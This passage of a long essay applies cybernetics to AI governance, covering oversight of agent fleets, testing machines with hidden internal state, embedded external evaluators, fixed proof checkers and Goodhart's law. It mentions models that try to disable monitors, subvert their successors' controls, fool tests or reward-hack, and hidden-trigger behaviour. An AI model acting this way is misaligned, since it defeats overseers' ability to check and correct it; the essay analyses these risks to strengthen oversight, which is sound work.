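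Larger fleets are harder to oversee because the number of pairs of agents that might affect each other grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 such pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 1,000 form 499,500. Companies that make it easier to launch agents therefore outgrow their capacity for oversight sooner, which the paper calls the "zero-touch deployment paradox". One of its remedies, another example of buffering, is to divide the fleet into isolated cells. If 1,000 agents work in 100 cells of ten, only 4,500 pairs can interact directly.

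A second target concerns chains of failures. If each failure triggers k others on average, and k is below 1, a single failure leads in the long run to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

failures. The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. At 1 or above, the expected total has no limit.

The paper's treatment of human oversight is less convincing. It requires the human overseers' variety, multiplied by the gain from their tools, to be at least as great as the agents' variety, and it asserts that oversight without such tools "fails mathematically". This argument relies on the version of Ashby's law that leaves out buffering. The paper also concedes that the variety of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate, so a company would struggle to show that it met the requirement.

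The framework does come with three studies of public records, though they test its categories more than its remedies:

- In 62 reported failures of AI agents, 82% involved more than one of the four scales. The paper had predicted that a sizeable share would begin in groups of agents or in human oversight, but only 15% did. Most, 84%, began with a single agent.
- None of 22 software tools for managing agents fully covered the interactions between agents.
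- All 35 company deployments fell in the lowest of five bands of maturity. The paper had expected human oversight to be their weakest point, but the weakest was again the interaction between agents.

A language model sorted the failures into categories, and the first author settled the disagreements. When a model from another company repeated the sorting, agreement was 0.64 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect. The study of deployments counted a safeguard as absent if the company had not publicly described it, which probably makes practice look worse than it is.

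The paper reports its failed predictions, but none of its studies compares fleets that have federated supervision with fleets that lack it, or measures whether alarms that bypass the hierarchy bring a faster response. The closest evidence is a lesson from the authors' own work on large agent platforms, where overrides and rollbacks stayed reliable only if people regularly rehearsed them.

### The observer joins the system

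Nesting does not settle how to treat the regulator at the top, who observes everyone else. The anthropologist Margaret Mead raised this question in 1967, in an address to the newly founded American Society for Cybernetics. She asked its members to take responsibility for the social effects of their ideas, and suggested that the society apply cybernetics to its own organisation. Heinz von Foerster published her address under the title "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" and developed the idea into a programme. He argued that a complete theory of the brain must explain how a brain came to write it. Likewise, people who study regulation must account for their own part in it.

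For AI governance, this means that an evaluation is also an intervention. Johnson (2026) argues in *Measuring the Machine* that tests of language models help shape what the models appear to be. In one example from 2022, Google's PaLM answered a survey question about religion differently depending on whether it was asked how important or how unimportant religion was. This is good evidence that the wording of a test affects the result, but it doesn't show that the test changed the model, which would require the model to keep some trace of it. Training the model on the test results would change it, a problem related to what researchers call performative prediction.

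*Second-Order Recursions of First-Order Cybernetics* (2022) describes a tension in the field between a theory of recursion and a theory of control. In practice, if regulators are always part of what they regulate, nobody has a fully detached view of an AI system, but some observers are still much more detached than others. For example, an auditor whose pay does not depend on the result is better placed to judge the system than the developer's sales department.

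### Machines with a history

Von Foerster's distinction between trivial and non-trivial machines makes the argument more precise. A trivial machine, such as a doorbell, always gives the same output for the same input. A non-trivial machine, such as a combination lock, has an internal state that affects its output and changes as it runs, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times. The effect of dialling a 7 on the lock depends on the numbers dialled before it.

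Suppose a machine has four possible inputs and four possible outputs. If it is trivial, a table with four rows describes it completely, and each row holds one of four outputs. The number of possible machines is

4⁴ = 256

and four trials are enough to find out which one it is. Now give the machine four internal states. Its table needs a row for each combination of input and state, which makes 16 rows. Each row must specify an output and a next state, for which there are also 16 combinations. The number of possible machines is

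16¹⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹

Von Foerster concluded that outside testing cannot in general reveal how a non-trivial machine works. The large number of candidate machines, 1.8 × 10¹⁹, is not enough to establish this, because 32 answers would reduce it to one if each left only a quarter of the candidates. Real tests are less efficient, but a finite series of them can identify a small machine of known size that can always return to its earlier states.

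The serious difficulty is that testers usually don't know how many states a machine has or how to reach them. A machine with 20 internal states can give harmless outputs until it receives one particular sequence of 19 inputs. With four possible inputs at each step, there are 4¹⁹ possible sequences, about 275 billion. A tester who has tried a billion of them without incident has covered less than 0.4%.

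A language model with fixed weights and no memory is close to a trivial machine, although its outputs are probabilities and its possible inputs are too numerous to try. An agent built around the model is non-trivial, because its notes, tools and instructions act as an internal state. If it can rewrite them, it may respond differently to the same request next month. Testing may also change the agent, because the agent may record the test in its memory.

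The position improves greatly for a regulator who can look inside. Anyone who can read the 20-state machine's table will find the dangerous run of inputs without a single trial. With AI agents, inspection gives only part of this advantage:

- People can read an agent's notes, instructions and permissions, because these are mostly text.
- A digital fingerprint of the weights can show whether they have changed since the last test, but not what the change does.
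- Testers can copy the agent and start every test from the same state, which nobody can do with a company or a school. The original then keeps no memory of the tests.

An overseer can also reset the agent to a tested state before every task. This erases its history, including whatever it has learned, and makes it behave much more like a trivial machine. Von Foerster objected to treating people this way, and complained that schools turn unpredictable children into predictable ones. For a machine that handles other people's money, predictability may be worth the loss. Resetting before each task is itself a fixed rule, and it works by removing variety that overseers would otherwise have to match.

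### Teubner's reflexive law

In the 1980s the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner used similar ideas to explain why laws meant to reform companies, schools and families so often failed to achieve their aims. He drew on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described law, the economy and science as self-referring systems, each of which interprets events in its own terms, such as legality for courts and cost for companies. A company's managers therefore treat a new statute as a price, a risk or an opportunity rather than a simple command, and respond accordingly. On this view, legislators can disturb a company but cannot determine what it does.

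Teubner described three ways regulation fails, sometimes called the regulatory trilemma. The AI examples illustrate his scheme but do not come from him.

- The regulated field may not respond. A developer files the risk report that the law demands and trains its models exactly as before.
- The law may damage the field. Safety researchers stop writing down their doubts because a court might later use the notes against the company.
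- The field may damage the law. Inspectors depend so heavily on the developer's expertise that they adopt its definition of "safe".

His remedy, reflexive law, regulates procedures and leaves the results to the people involved. Collective bargaining is a standard example. Labour law can settle who may negotiate, what each side may do and what makes an agreement binding, and leave the two sides to agree on the wage. A reflexive AI statute might require developers to test their models, publish the results, give the safety team power to delay a release and protect employees who report problems, without defining how safe a model must be.

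The claim that law can never steer another system directly is hard to test. For example, governments banned lead in petrol and oil companies stopped adding it, which looks like direct steering. A follower of Teubner could reply that the companies merely adjusted to a disturbance in their own terms. If every success can be redescribed this way, no result could count against the theory. Researchers could test the more modest claim that procedural duties work better than fixed outcomes where regulators know much less than the companies they regulate.

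Teubner's argument also fits AI companies better than AI systems. A legislature cannot directly edit a company's reasoning, but a developer can change a model's weights, restore an old version or switch the model off. An agent that could undo those changes would be closer to the kind of system Teubner had in mind.

Reflexive law also uses fixed rules. A duty to publish test results is written in advance, and a judge can check whether the company has met it. The adaptation happens within the procedure, which raises the worry that the company judges its own conduct.

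### Feedback about the target

Every control loop needs someone to choose its set-point. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies second-order cybernetics to that choice. It distinguishes normative uncertainty, where designers need more information about an existing standard, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not agreed on a standard. For example, a city can measure how often its face-recognition system misidentifies people, but it can't determine by measurement how much privacy residents should give up for a faster arrest.

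The philosopher Ruth Chang, who coined the term "hard choice", uses it for a choice in which neither option is better and the two are not equal, because they are valuable in different ways. Dobbe and colleagues extend her idea from one person's choice to groups with conflicting interests and unequal power. They doubt that designers can avoid these conflicts by having a machine learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Some preferences barely show in behaviour, and observing people closely enough to learn the rest may wrong them.

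Their answer is to treat dissent as feedback. An ordinary error signal shows that a system has missed its target, whereas an objection from the people it affects may show that the target is wrong. They want room for such objections at four stages:

- when developers decide what the system is for and whom it serves
- when they choose what it will represent, for example which facts about a person
- when they choose what it will optimise and how to check the result
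- when it goes into use, at which point people need both "exit" (a way to leave) and "voice" (a way to press for changes)

Voice matters more when people depend on a service, because exit is then of little use. If disagreement persists at the design stage, Dobbe and colleagues want developers to keep the option of not building the system open.

The framework Dobbe and colleagues propose fills a gap in the engineering case for feedback, but they describe it as a conceptual depiction and report no trial of it. They also give no general rule for deciding whose objection should prevail or when a debate is over. A company that runs its own complaints channel can hear objections and change nothing, and Dobbe and colleagues accept that real success will need democratic bodies with power over developers.

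A 2024 proposal for cybernetic governance deals with a different problem, which is that many bodies of law can apply to one technology. Its example is an imaginary soldier with a powered exoskeleton, edited genes and a computer link to the brain. The laws of war, human rights law, data protection law and codes on medical experiments might all apply, under different authorities. The proposal uses Ashby's law to suggest three responses: add more kinds of rules, limit the complexity of the technology, or set general principles above the specific rules, which is called meta-regulation. According to the proposal, more rules can leave people unsure which one applies, and general principles can leave gaps.

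The proposal calls for more adaptive tools than traditional law, but its example of meta-regulation, the Martens Clause, is a fixed text. The clause, in the preamble to a Hague Convention of 1899, places people in war under the protection of "the laws of humanity" where no specific rule covers their case. It can apply to weapons that nobody had imagined in 1899 without being amended, but someone has to interpret it, so the flexibility lies with the interpreter. A fixed rule can also limit the technology. The proposal therefore gives no reason to prefer rules that keep changing, and it has not been tested in practice.

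### Testable claims and analogies

The literature on recursion mixes claims that an experiment could refute with ways of describing things. The table separates some of them.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Departments that supervise their own agents catch more failures than a central team of the same total size | Equal or worse detection in comparable fleets |
| Alarms that bypass managers speed up the response to serious failures | No difference in repeated drills |
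| Testing an agent that has a memory changes its later behaviour | The same behaviour in tested and untested copies |
| Channels for dissent expose safety problems earlier | No earlier discovery in comparable projects that have them |
| Every viable organisation has Beer's five functions | A surviving organisation without one of them, if people could first agree on how to recognise each function |
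| Law cannot directly steer another self-referring system | Unclear, because the theory can redescribe apparent successes |

Any large company that runs AI agents could test the first three with its own systems. The published work on recursion described here includes no such comparison, so the case for nesting still rests mainly on Ashby's arithmetic and experience in other fields.

Ideas about higher orders of cybernetics are further from being tested. Some writers use "third-order" for an observer who belongs to a wider society, and others use it for governance that is itself governed. Von Foerster discouraged such numbering because he thought observers could only count themselves as part of the system or not.

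Jiříčková, in *Towards Fourth-Order Cybernetics in AI Governance*, adds a further order and describes a "fourth-order" system as one that redefines itself within its surroundings. Jiříčková sensibly advises small companies to monitor their AI tools, hold regular reviews with staff and users, watch for new laws and public concerns, and revise their own risk policies in response. But two nested loops describe all of this, one that corrects the tool and one that revises the policy. The term "fourth-order" adds no prediction, and the paper's three companies are illustrations rather than cases anyone has studied.

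One of those companies is a small lender that uses AI to decide on loans. It follows the European Union's AI Act, which requires testing, records and human review for credit decisions, and adapts its own thresholds within those limits. Jiříčková would also let a company revise what it considers "high risk" as it learns. This is fairly safe for the lender, because it can add categories but cannot repeal the Act. Without the Act, the lender could end a violation by reclassifying the risk.

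## The case for fixed rules and an outside judge

Defenders of fixed rules don't want anyone to be able to end a violation by relabelling it, as the lender could. They would write the requirements in advance and leave the verdict to an outside judge, a checker or authority that neither the AI system nor its maker can alter. They worry about who may change the standard and who decides whether the system has met it. Few object to measuring and correcting the system.

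### Rules that people can read and contest

In 2013 the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed that governments constantly update detailed regulations, the way programmers update code. His chapter *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, in the book *Beyond Transparency*, describes speed limits that would adjust to traffic and weather, and cameras that would automatically fine speeding drivers.

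Suppose such a system fines a driver for doing 70 km/h on a road where the limit had just dropped from 80 to 60. To contest the fine, she has to find out what the limit was when she passed the camera, whether the sign showed it, and how the software chose it. With an ordinary limit, the speed reading would be the only thing to dispute. Naked Capitalism's *Algorithmic Regulation, “Code is Law,” and the Case of Ferguson* (2014) raised this objection to O'Reilly's scheme, arguing that all software has bugs and that people wrongly penalised by it have no real appeal if the code is secret, because they cannot look for the bug.

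AI developers also need to know, before they spend months training a model, which tests it must pass. If the regulator changes the tests halfway through, the company cannot plan, and a court will find it hard to say which duty the company broke.

Fixed rules can also make power more trustworthy. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider describes some of the rules that online communities can use to govern themselves as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. For example, a proposal with 51% of the vote always passes. No system is really neutral, but people can expect a rigid one to follow its rules rather than the wishes of whoever runs it. Schneider calls this "credible neutrality", a term borrowed from Vitalik Buterin.

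Schneider also makes much of the argument against fixed rules. He argues that when rules are clear, someone will find a way to violate their spirit for private advantage. Complicated rules favour experts; few people understand campaign-finance law, for example. Schneider used to think that online communities needed deterministic software at their foundation. He is now reluctantly considering an AI agent that would run a community by interpreting a constitution written in plain language, perhaps with a supermajority vote that could overrule the agent.

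O'Reilly faces the same trade-off, because a secret standard is harder to cheat but also harder to contest. He wants the data behind automatic decisions to be open to inspection where possible, yet he notes that Google keeps details of its search algorithm secret so that nobody can game it.

This is a good argument for publishing standards, but a published standard can still change. An electronic sign and a stored record of every adjustment would give the driver most of what she needs for her appeal. Stability matters more to the AI developer, who has to plan months ahead and needs some assurance that today's rule will still apply then.

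### Errors that nobody can undo

In chapter 12 of his *Introduction*, Ashby remarks that a regulator driven by error cannot be perfect. This limitation matters most when a single error can cause a disaster.

Suppose that each new version of an AI system has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, and that its developers can discover the fault only by running it. The chance of at least one such disaster in 30 versions is

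1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

and in 100 versions it is about 0.63. Faster correction does not lower these figures, because it comes after the harm. Something has to act before the version runs, such as a rule that no untested version may connect to the internet.

*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) finds this weakness in the logs that AI companies keep. A log helps developers improve later versions, but it does not prevent the harm it records.

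Supporters of feedback can reply that people who write rules also need information, and that they usually get it from failures. Sawaf's own examples support this reply. The United States wrote the independence of financial auditors into law in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after earlier arrangements had failed. Banking supervisors began deciding how much capital banks need after banks had judged it badly. Both rules resulted from slow feedback, in which scandals led to legislation.

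There are two ways to act before the first disaster. One is to set a rule broad enough to cover dangers nobody has thought of, such as refusing every action not on an approved list. The other is to respond to warning signs, as Ashby's animals change their behaviour well before they reach the limits of survival. For example, a developer might stop a training run after a model tried and failed to disable its monitor. Feedback is therefore enough only if recognisable warning signs come before a disaster. When there are none, only the broad rule helps, even though it may block useful work.

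### Nobody should judge their own case

Sawaf argues that AI self-governance is incoherent, applying the old legal maxim that nobody should be a judge in their own case. He defines governance as the exercise of authority, oversight and accountability, which in his view requires two parties. Some activities still work with only one party. A selfie is still a photograph, and a self-driving car still carries passengers. Sawaf thinks governance is more like refereeing or licensing. A football team that officiates its own match is not refereeing, and drivers who issue their own licences are not licensed.

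Most oversight of AI fails this standard. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published policies saying what they will do when their models reach certain levels of ability, but each company sets its own thresholds, runs its own evaluations and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Public regulators are independent, but they lack access to the systems and, under laws such as the EU AI Act, rely on what the companies report.

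Sawaf then imagines a system that checks its outputs against its own principles and catches every fault. He says that even this would not be governance, because the system could not establish that its checking was sound. If the system drifted, its checks would drift too.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in one task out of 100, and a checker misses one harmful answer in ten. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, a harmful answer gets past the checker in one task out of 1,000. If the checker is a copy of the model with the same blind spots, it may miss every harmful answer. Harmful answers would then get past it in one task out of 100, and the records would show no failures.

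Sawaf accepts that self-evaluation can be reliable when the evaluator's failures are independent of the system's. He says an AI system judging itself cannot meet this condition. A company can get closer to it by using another developer's model as the checker, or by giving the decision to a team whose pay does not depend on the release. Independence therefore comes in degrees, so "incoherent" is too strong a word. His definition also doesn't settle whether internal controls are useful, and controls that prevent harm are worth having whatever they are called. Sawaf wants safety engineering to continue. His distinction between capability and legitimacy still holds, because a company cannot independently verify its own work even if its internal checks are excellent.

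His remedy is a "judgment layer" between an AI system and its users. Everything would pass through it in both directions, so it would receive each request before the system did and each output before it took effect. Sawaf sets several requirements:

- Somebody other than the AI provider must build, host and maintain the layer.
- It must answer to another body and be able to apply rules made by public authorities.
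- It must work as fast as the AI system, unlike courts and auditors, which act after the event or at intervals.
- Outsiders must be able to inspect its decisions without relying on the provider's word.

Sawaf reports no trial of the design and leaves its technical form to a later paper. He also leaves open who would run the layer, where its authority would come from and how countries would coordinate. The layer would not cover models that run on somebody's own computer or in an isolated network. Sawaf grades other schemes as pass or fail across the whole range of threats, from harmful answers through deliberate misuse to AI systems that act without permission. His own scheme might not pass, because someone who wanted to misuse a model could run it locally.

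A layer between an AI system and its users handles only what passes between them, so it can also miss self-modification. A system that rewrites training code inside a company may send nothing to any user until the next version is finished. An outside judge needs access inside the company to evaluate that kind of change.

### Outside judges with inside access

AI companies began to let such outsiders in during the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, but evaluators can study that information and publish their conclusions. METR will publish its risk assessments, and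 Anthropic cannot veto them. But the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

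The work of two of them bears directly on self-modifying AI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They plan to examine training, evaluations and the models' use inside the company, and to find out whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a test without doing what the test is for).

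Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Safety researchers made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about the scope of the work. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain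 publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and outsiders learned of the dispute within three weeks of the announcement. Without that right, people could easily mistake a narrow assessment that found nothing for a broad one.

On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House's AI task force that each would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines.

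None of this yet amounts to a full outside judge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison a month before METR's team started, arguing that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order it to change. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In control-loop terms, the embedded evaluators are an additional sensor, while the company keeps the actuator and decides how much the sensor may measure. The evaluators still have some influence, because a critical report can embarrass a company or prompt a government to act.

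### A judge that the machine cannot rewrite

Human assessors may have friends in the company, and they cannot check every change that a fast system makes to itself. Some researchers have therefore turned to mathematical proof to judge these changes. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

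The designer gives the machine a utility function, which is a number for it to maximise, and a set of axioms describing its hardware, its surroundings and its own code. While the machine works on its tasks, part of it searches for a proof of a statement of this form:

expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of keeping the old code and searching on

The right-hand side accounts for the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine should not settle for a small gain when waiting would be worth more. When it finds a proof, it switches to the new code. That code may change how the machine searches for proofs, since no part of the program is exempt. Pesce (2026), in *Delayed Neutrons*, a paper on governing AI that improves itself, sees a weakness here. Although the goal stays fixed, "the judge belongs to the judged", because the proof search that approves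 rewrites is part of the program being rewritten.

A theorem of the logician Martin Löb shows why that is a problem. Suppose an AI system wants to build a more capable successor. It cannot check all of the successor's future decisions in advance, so it needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. If the successor uses the same logic, the first system has to establish, for every statement P, that

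if this logic proves P, then P is true.

Löb's theorem states that a logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this logic proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. For example, if the logic could prove "if this logic proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, and from that contradiction it could prove anything. A consistent logic of this kind therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

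A self-modifying AI could approve a successor with a weaker logic, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so each generation would be able to prove less than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in a 2013 draft. Pesce judges that the draft offers some ways around it but only partly resolves it.

The obstacle applies to proof, so a system may still have good evidence, such as a long record of success, that its successors will be reliable. A separate system with a stronger logic could supply the missing proof, though people would need a reason to trust that system.

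Pesce avoids the obstacle by asking no system to certify itself. He keeps the standard and the judge outside the cycle of improvement:

- The proof checker is a program of a few thousand lines that confirms only that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Nobody retrains it, and the AI agents cannot touch it.
- People write the specification, which is the precise statement of what they want, and sign every change to it.
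- Tests may become stricter automatically, but loosening one requires a human signature.

Within these limits the agents may try as often as they like. Pesce distinguishes compounding, in which better systems help build still better ones, from self-authorship, in which a system chooses its own direction. People often combine the two when they talk about recursive self-improvement. His arrangement is meant to allow compounding without self-authorship. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself under rules it could not change.

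He also expects the fixed judge to help progress, because agents that can fool their test will eventually do so, and later improvements will then build on work that only appears to be correct. He makes this complaint about the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, which kept the name of Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine but replaced its proofs with benchmark scores.

Pesce's scheme is itself a feedback loop. An agent submits its work, and if the checker rejects it, the agent tries again. He calls the specification the set-point and the verification the sensor. The agent can't alter either one, just as the adapting part of Ashby's homeostat can't alter the alarm limit.

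A proof covers only what somebody has specified. Suppose a programmer wants software that sorts a list but requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The programmer can add that the output must contain the same items as the input, but a program that sorts the list correctly and also sends it to a stranger would still pass. People can find and close such gaps for a sorting program, but nobody has written a comparable specification of "honest" or "harmless".

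Pesce concedes that a system that faithfully pursues a wrong goal would pass every check, and that people must judge the goals. He also says that a proof holds only if its assumptions do, including that the mathematical model matches the physical machine. But he goes too far when he writes that the agent's dispositions "stop mattering", because that is true only for the properties the proof covers.

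Requiring a human signature has limits too. If agents draft the changes and a tired employee signs fifty a day, the agents are in effect writing the specification. A stricter test is also not always safer, since it might block an urgent repair.

A fixed checker is most useful where people can state exactly what they want, such as "No agent can write to the audit log." That requirement concerns the ordinary software around a model, which is much easier to reason about than the model's weights. Proofs may therefore protect overseers' tools long before anyone can prove that a model has good values.

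### Who chooses the goal?

Someone still has to write the specification, and the last argument for fixed rules is that government by feedback makes this choice too easy to overlook. O'Reilly wrote that successful regulation has four features:

- a deep understanding of the desired outcome
- measurement in real time of whether the outcome is being achieved
- algorithms that make adjustments as new data arrive
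- a periodic, deeper check of whether the algorithms themselves are working

O'Reilly's model is the way Google deals with spam. When its engineers find a new kind, they quickly change the rules. By contrast, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission identifies a suspicious hedge fund, a long investigation and negotiation follow. He would still have lasting laws set goals, rights, authorities and limits in broad terms, while officials keep revising the detailed regulations that carry them out.

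In February 2014 Tim McCormick, a reader of the chapter, asked O'Reilly on Twitter about problems where people can't agree on an outcome to start from because their values conflict. O'Reilly answered that a technique can be worth using even if it doesn't solve every problem. McCormick then asked what the goal of housing policy in San Francisco should be, and his record of the exchange contains no answer.

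That July, the writer Evgeny Morozov attacked the idea at length in *The rise of data and the death of politics* (Morozov, 2014). He argued that O'Reilly separates the ends of politics from the means. Almost everyone wants health, education and security, but people disagree about whether the state or the market should provide them, and that is a disagreement about how to live together. Presenting it as a choice between responsive feedback and outdated law hides the disagreement, and Morozov called the result "politics without politics".

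One of Morozov's examples is an Italian tool that compares what people spend with the income they declare. It can find someone who hides a modest income from the tax office, but it is no use against very rich families who move money offshore or have exemptions written into the law. The tool may work as its designers intended, so Morozov wants people to ask who benefits from it.

Morozov also connected O'Reilly's idea to Ashby's ultrastability. An ultrastable system can keep its balance without a list of the disturbances it will face. Morozov saw the appeal, and he accepted that feedback could help governments administer existing laws more efficiently. He even welcomed "some ultrastability" in the welfare state, for instance through a basic income. But he objected that a government that only adjusts to effects never has to deal with their causes. For example, it can respond to each person's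 poor health while ignoring what food companies sell.

Later scholars have taken up the criticism. *Algorithmic governance*, an overview in the journal Internet Policy Review, finds that O'Reilly overlooked how delegating disputed issues to automatic systems removes those issues from politics. The German media theorist Anna-Verena Nosthoff published a history of the criticism of cybernetics in 2026. In an interview with the Institute of Network Cultures that June, she identified the problem as "the depoliticization of adaptation". She pointed to nudging, which governments favoured after the 2008 financial crisis. Nudging steers individuals' choices and ignores the systemic causes of the crisis.

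Nosthoff does not think second-order cybernetics solves the problem by including the observer. In her view, it starts from the system and returns to it, whereas ethics starts with people whose claims lie outside the system. She still finds potential in Beer's work in Chile, because he rarely forgot its political purpose.

The criticism also applies to AI. Suppose a school introduces an AI tutor, and the developer adjusts it until complaints fall below a target. This feedback loop may meet its target without anyone asking whether the school should use an AI tutor.

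Fixed rules can also hide a choice. O'Reilly tells of an official in Honolulu who tried to change a procedure and was told it was against the law. When he asked to see the law, it turned out to be a policy somebody had introduced twenty years earlier. People had followed it for so long that they no longer recognised it as a decision.

Measurement can also start a debate. In 2011 O'Reilly cited an American programme that had given states $7.6 billion to help homeowners avoid foreclosure. After 18 months it had helped about 7,500 of them, while banks had foreclosed on 1.5 million. Such figures make it harder to claim that the existing programme is enough, though they can't determine what a government owes to people who fall behind on their mortgages.

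The danger is greatest when the people who run a feedback loop also choose what it measures. O'Reilly's division of labour would guard against this if legislatures actually set the goals. But even then, Morozov expects efficiency to take priority over democratic values, because those values are much harder to quantify.

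## Can a regulator measure what it is meant to hold steady?

Morozov's worry about values that are hard to quantify applies to every control loop, because a loop holds steady only what its sensor measures. The developers of an AI system may want it to be honest and safe, but they can measure only test scores, monitors' reports and the system's own account of its reasoning.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later, blunter form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This version is too strong as a general rule.

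Suppose a developer has many candidate versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score:

score = true quality + noise

Quality and noise are independent, both follow the normal bell curve around zero, and both vary by the same amount. A high score then owes as much to luck as to quality, on average, so

expected quality = score / 2

If the standard deviation of quality is 1 and there are 1,000 candidates, the winner's score will be about 4.6 on average and its quality about 2.3. Choosing by score is still worthwhile, because a candidate picked at random would have an average quality of 0, but the gain is only half the winner's score. If the noise had three times the variance of quality, the gain would be a quarter of the score. The developer can detect the shortfall by giving the winner a second test that was not used in the choice. If the noise in that test is independent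 of the noise in the first, the winner will score about 2.3 on average.

The halving depends on the noise being normal (bell-curve), so that very large errors almost never happen. The table compares normal noise with two kinds that have the same standard deviation but heavier tails, so extreme errors are more common.

| Score | Expected quality, normal noise | Expected quality, exponential tails | Expected quality, power-law tails |
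|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

(The exponential column uses a Laplace distribution and the power-law column a Student's t with three degrees of freedom.)

At a score of 2, the kind of noise hardly affects expected quality. With exponential tails, expected quality never rises above about 1.4, however high the score. With power-law tails, a score of 10 indicates lower expected quality than a score of 4, because it more likely comes from a huge error than from an extraordinary model. About one candidate in 5,000 will score above 10 with power-law noise, compared with fewer than one in a trillion with normal noise. So past a certain point, a developer who searches through more candidates ends up with a worse one.

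Errors in tests of AI systems probably have heavy tails. A flaw in a program usually loses it a few marks, but a model that finds a way to make the test report success gets full marks whatever the quality of its work. Assuming that the errors are independent noise is also optimistic, because training that rewards the score favours anything that raises it, including the errors.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

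A better sensor seems to require an understanding of the system. People often support this with a cybernetics theorem from Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", though the proof establishes something narrower than the title.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the same few keep recurring. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes produces outcome a and sometimes outcome b. If it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall, the outcomes would be more concentrated and the entropy lower. A regulator that minimizes entropy therefore produces only one outcome in each state. It might still alternate between two responses that lead to the same outcome, but that adds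 complication for no benefit, so the simplest of the best regulators gives one fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby called this assignment of responses to states a model of the system.

The model can contain very little information about the system. In the earlier example of eight disturbances and two responses, the best policy counts as a model, though it records only which half of the table a disturbance belongs to. If one response suits every state, always giving that response also counts as a model. The proof shows that the simplest of the best regulators is a fixed function of the system's state, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title.

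The theorem has two other limits that matter for oversight. It counts steady outcomes as success whether or not they are good, so a thermostat that held Ashby's tank at exactly 90°C would be a perfect regulator. It also assumes that the regulator can observe the system's state, which is in doubt when the system is a large AI model.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study of language models that check other models' work, offers a more useful version. It counts a checker's picture of a task as adequate if the picture merges two situations only when every possible answer would deserve the same verdict in both. For example, a checker that sees only the final answer to a mathematics problem cannot distinguish a model that solved the problem from one that copied the solution. If the two deserve different verdicts, making the checker more intelligent will not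 make up for the missing information.

Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2025 theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, which comes closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. It shows that an agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals must contain an approximate model of its surroundings, and that others can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues reject the usual reading of Conant and Ashby's theorem. In their view, it shows only that an agent that minimises entropy behaves deterministically.

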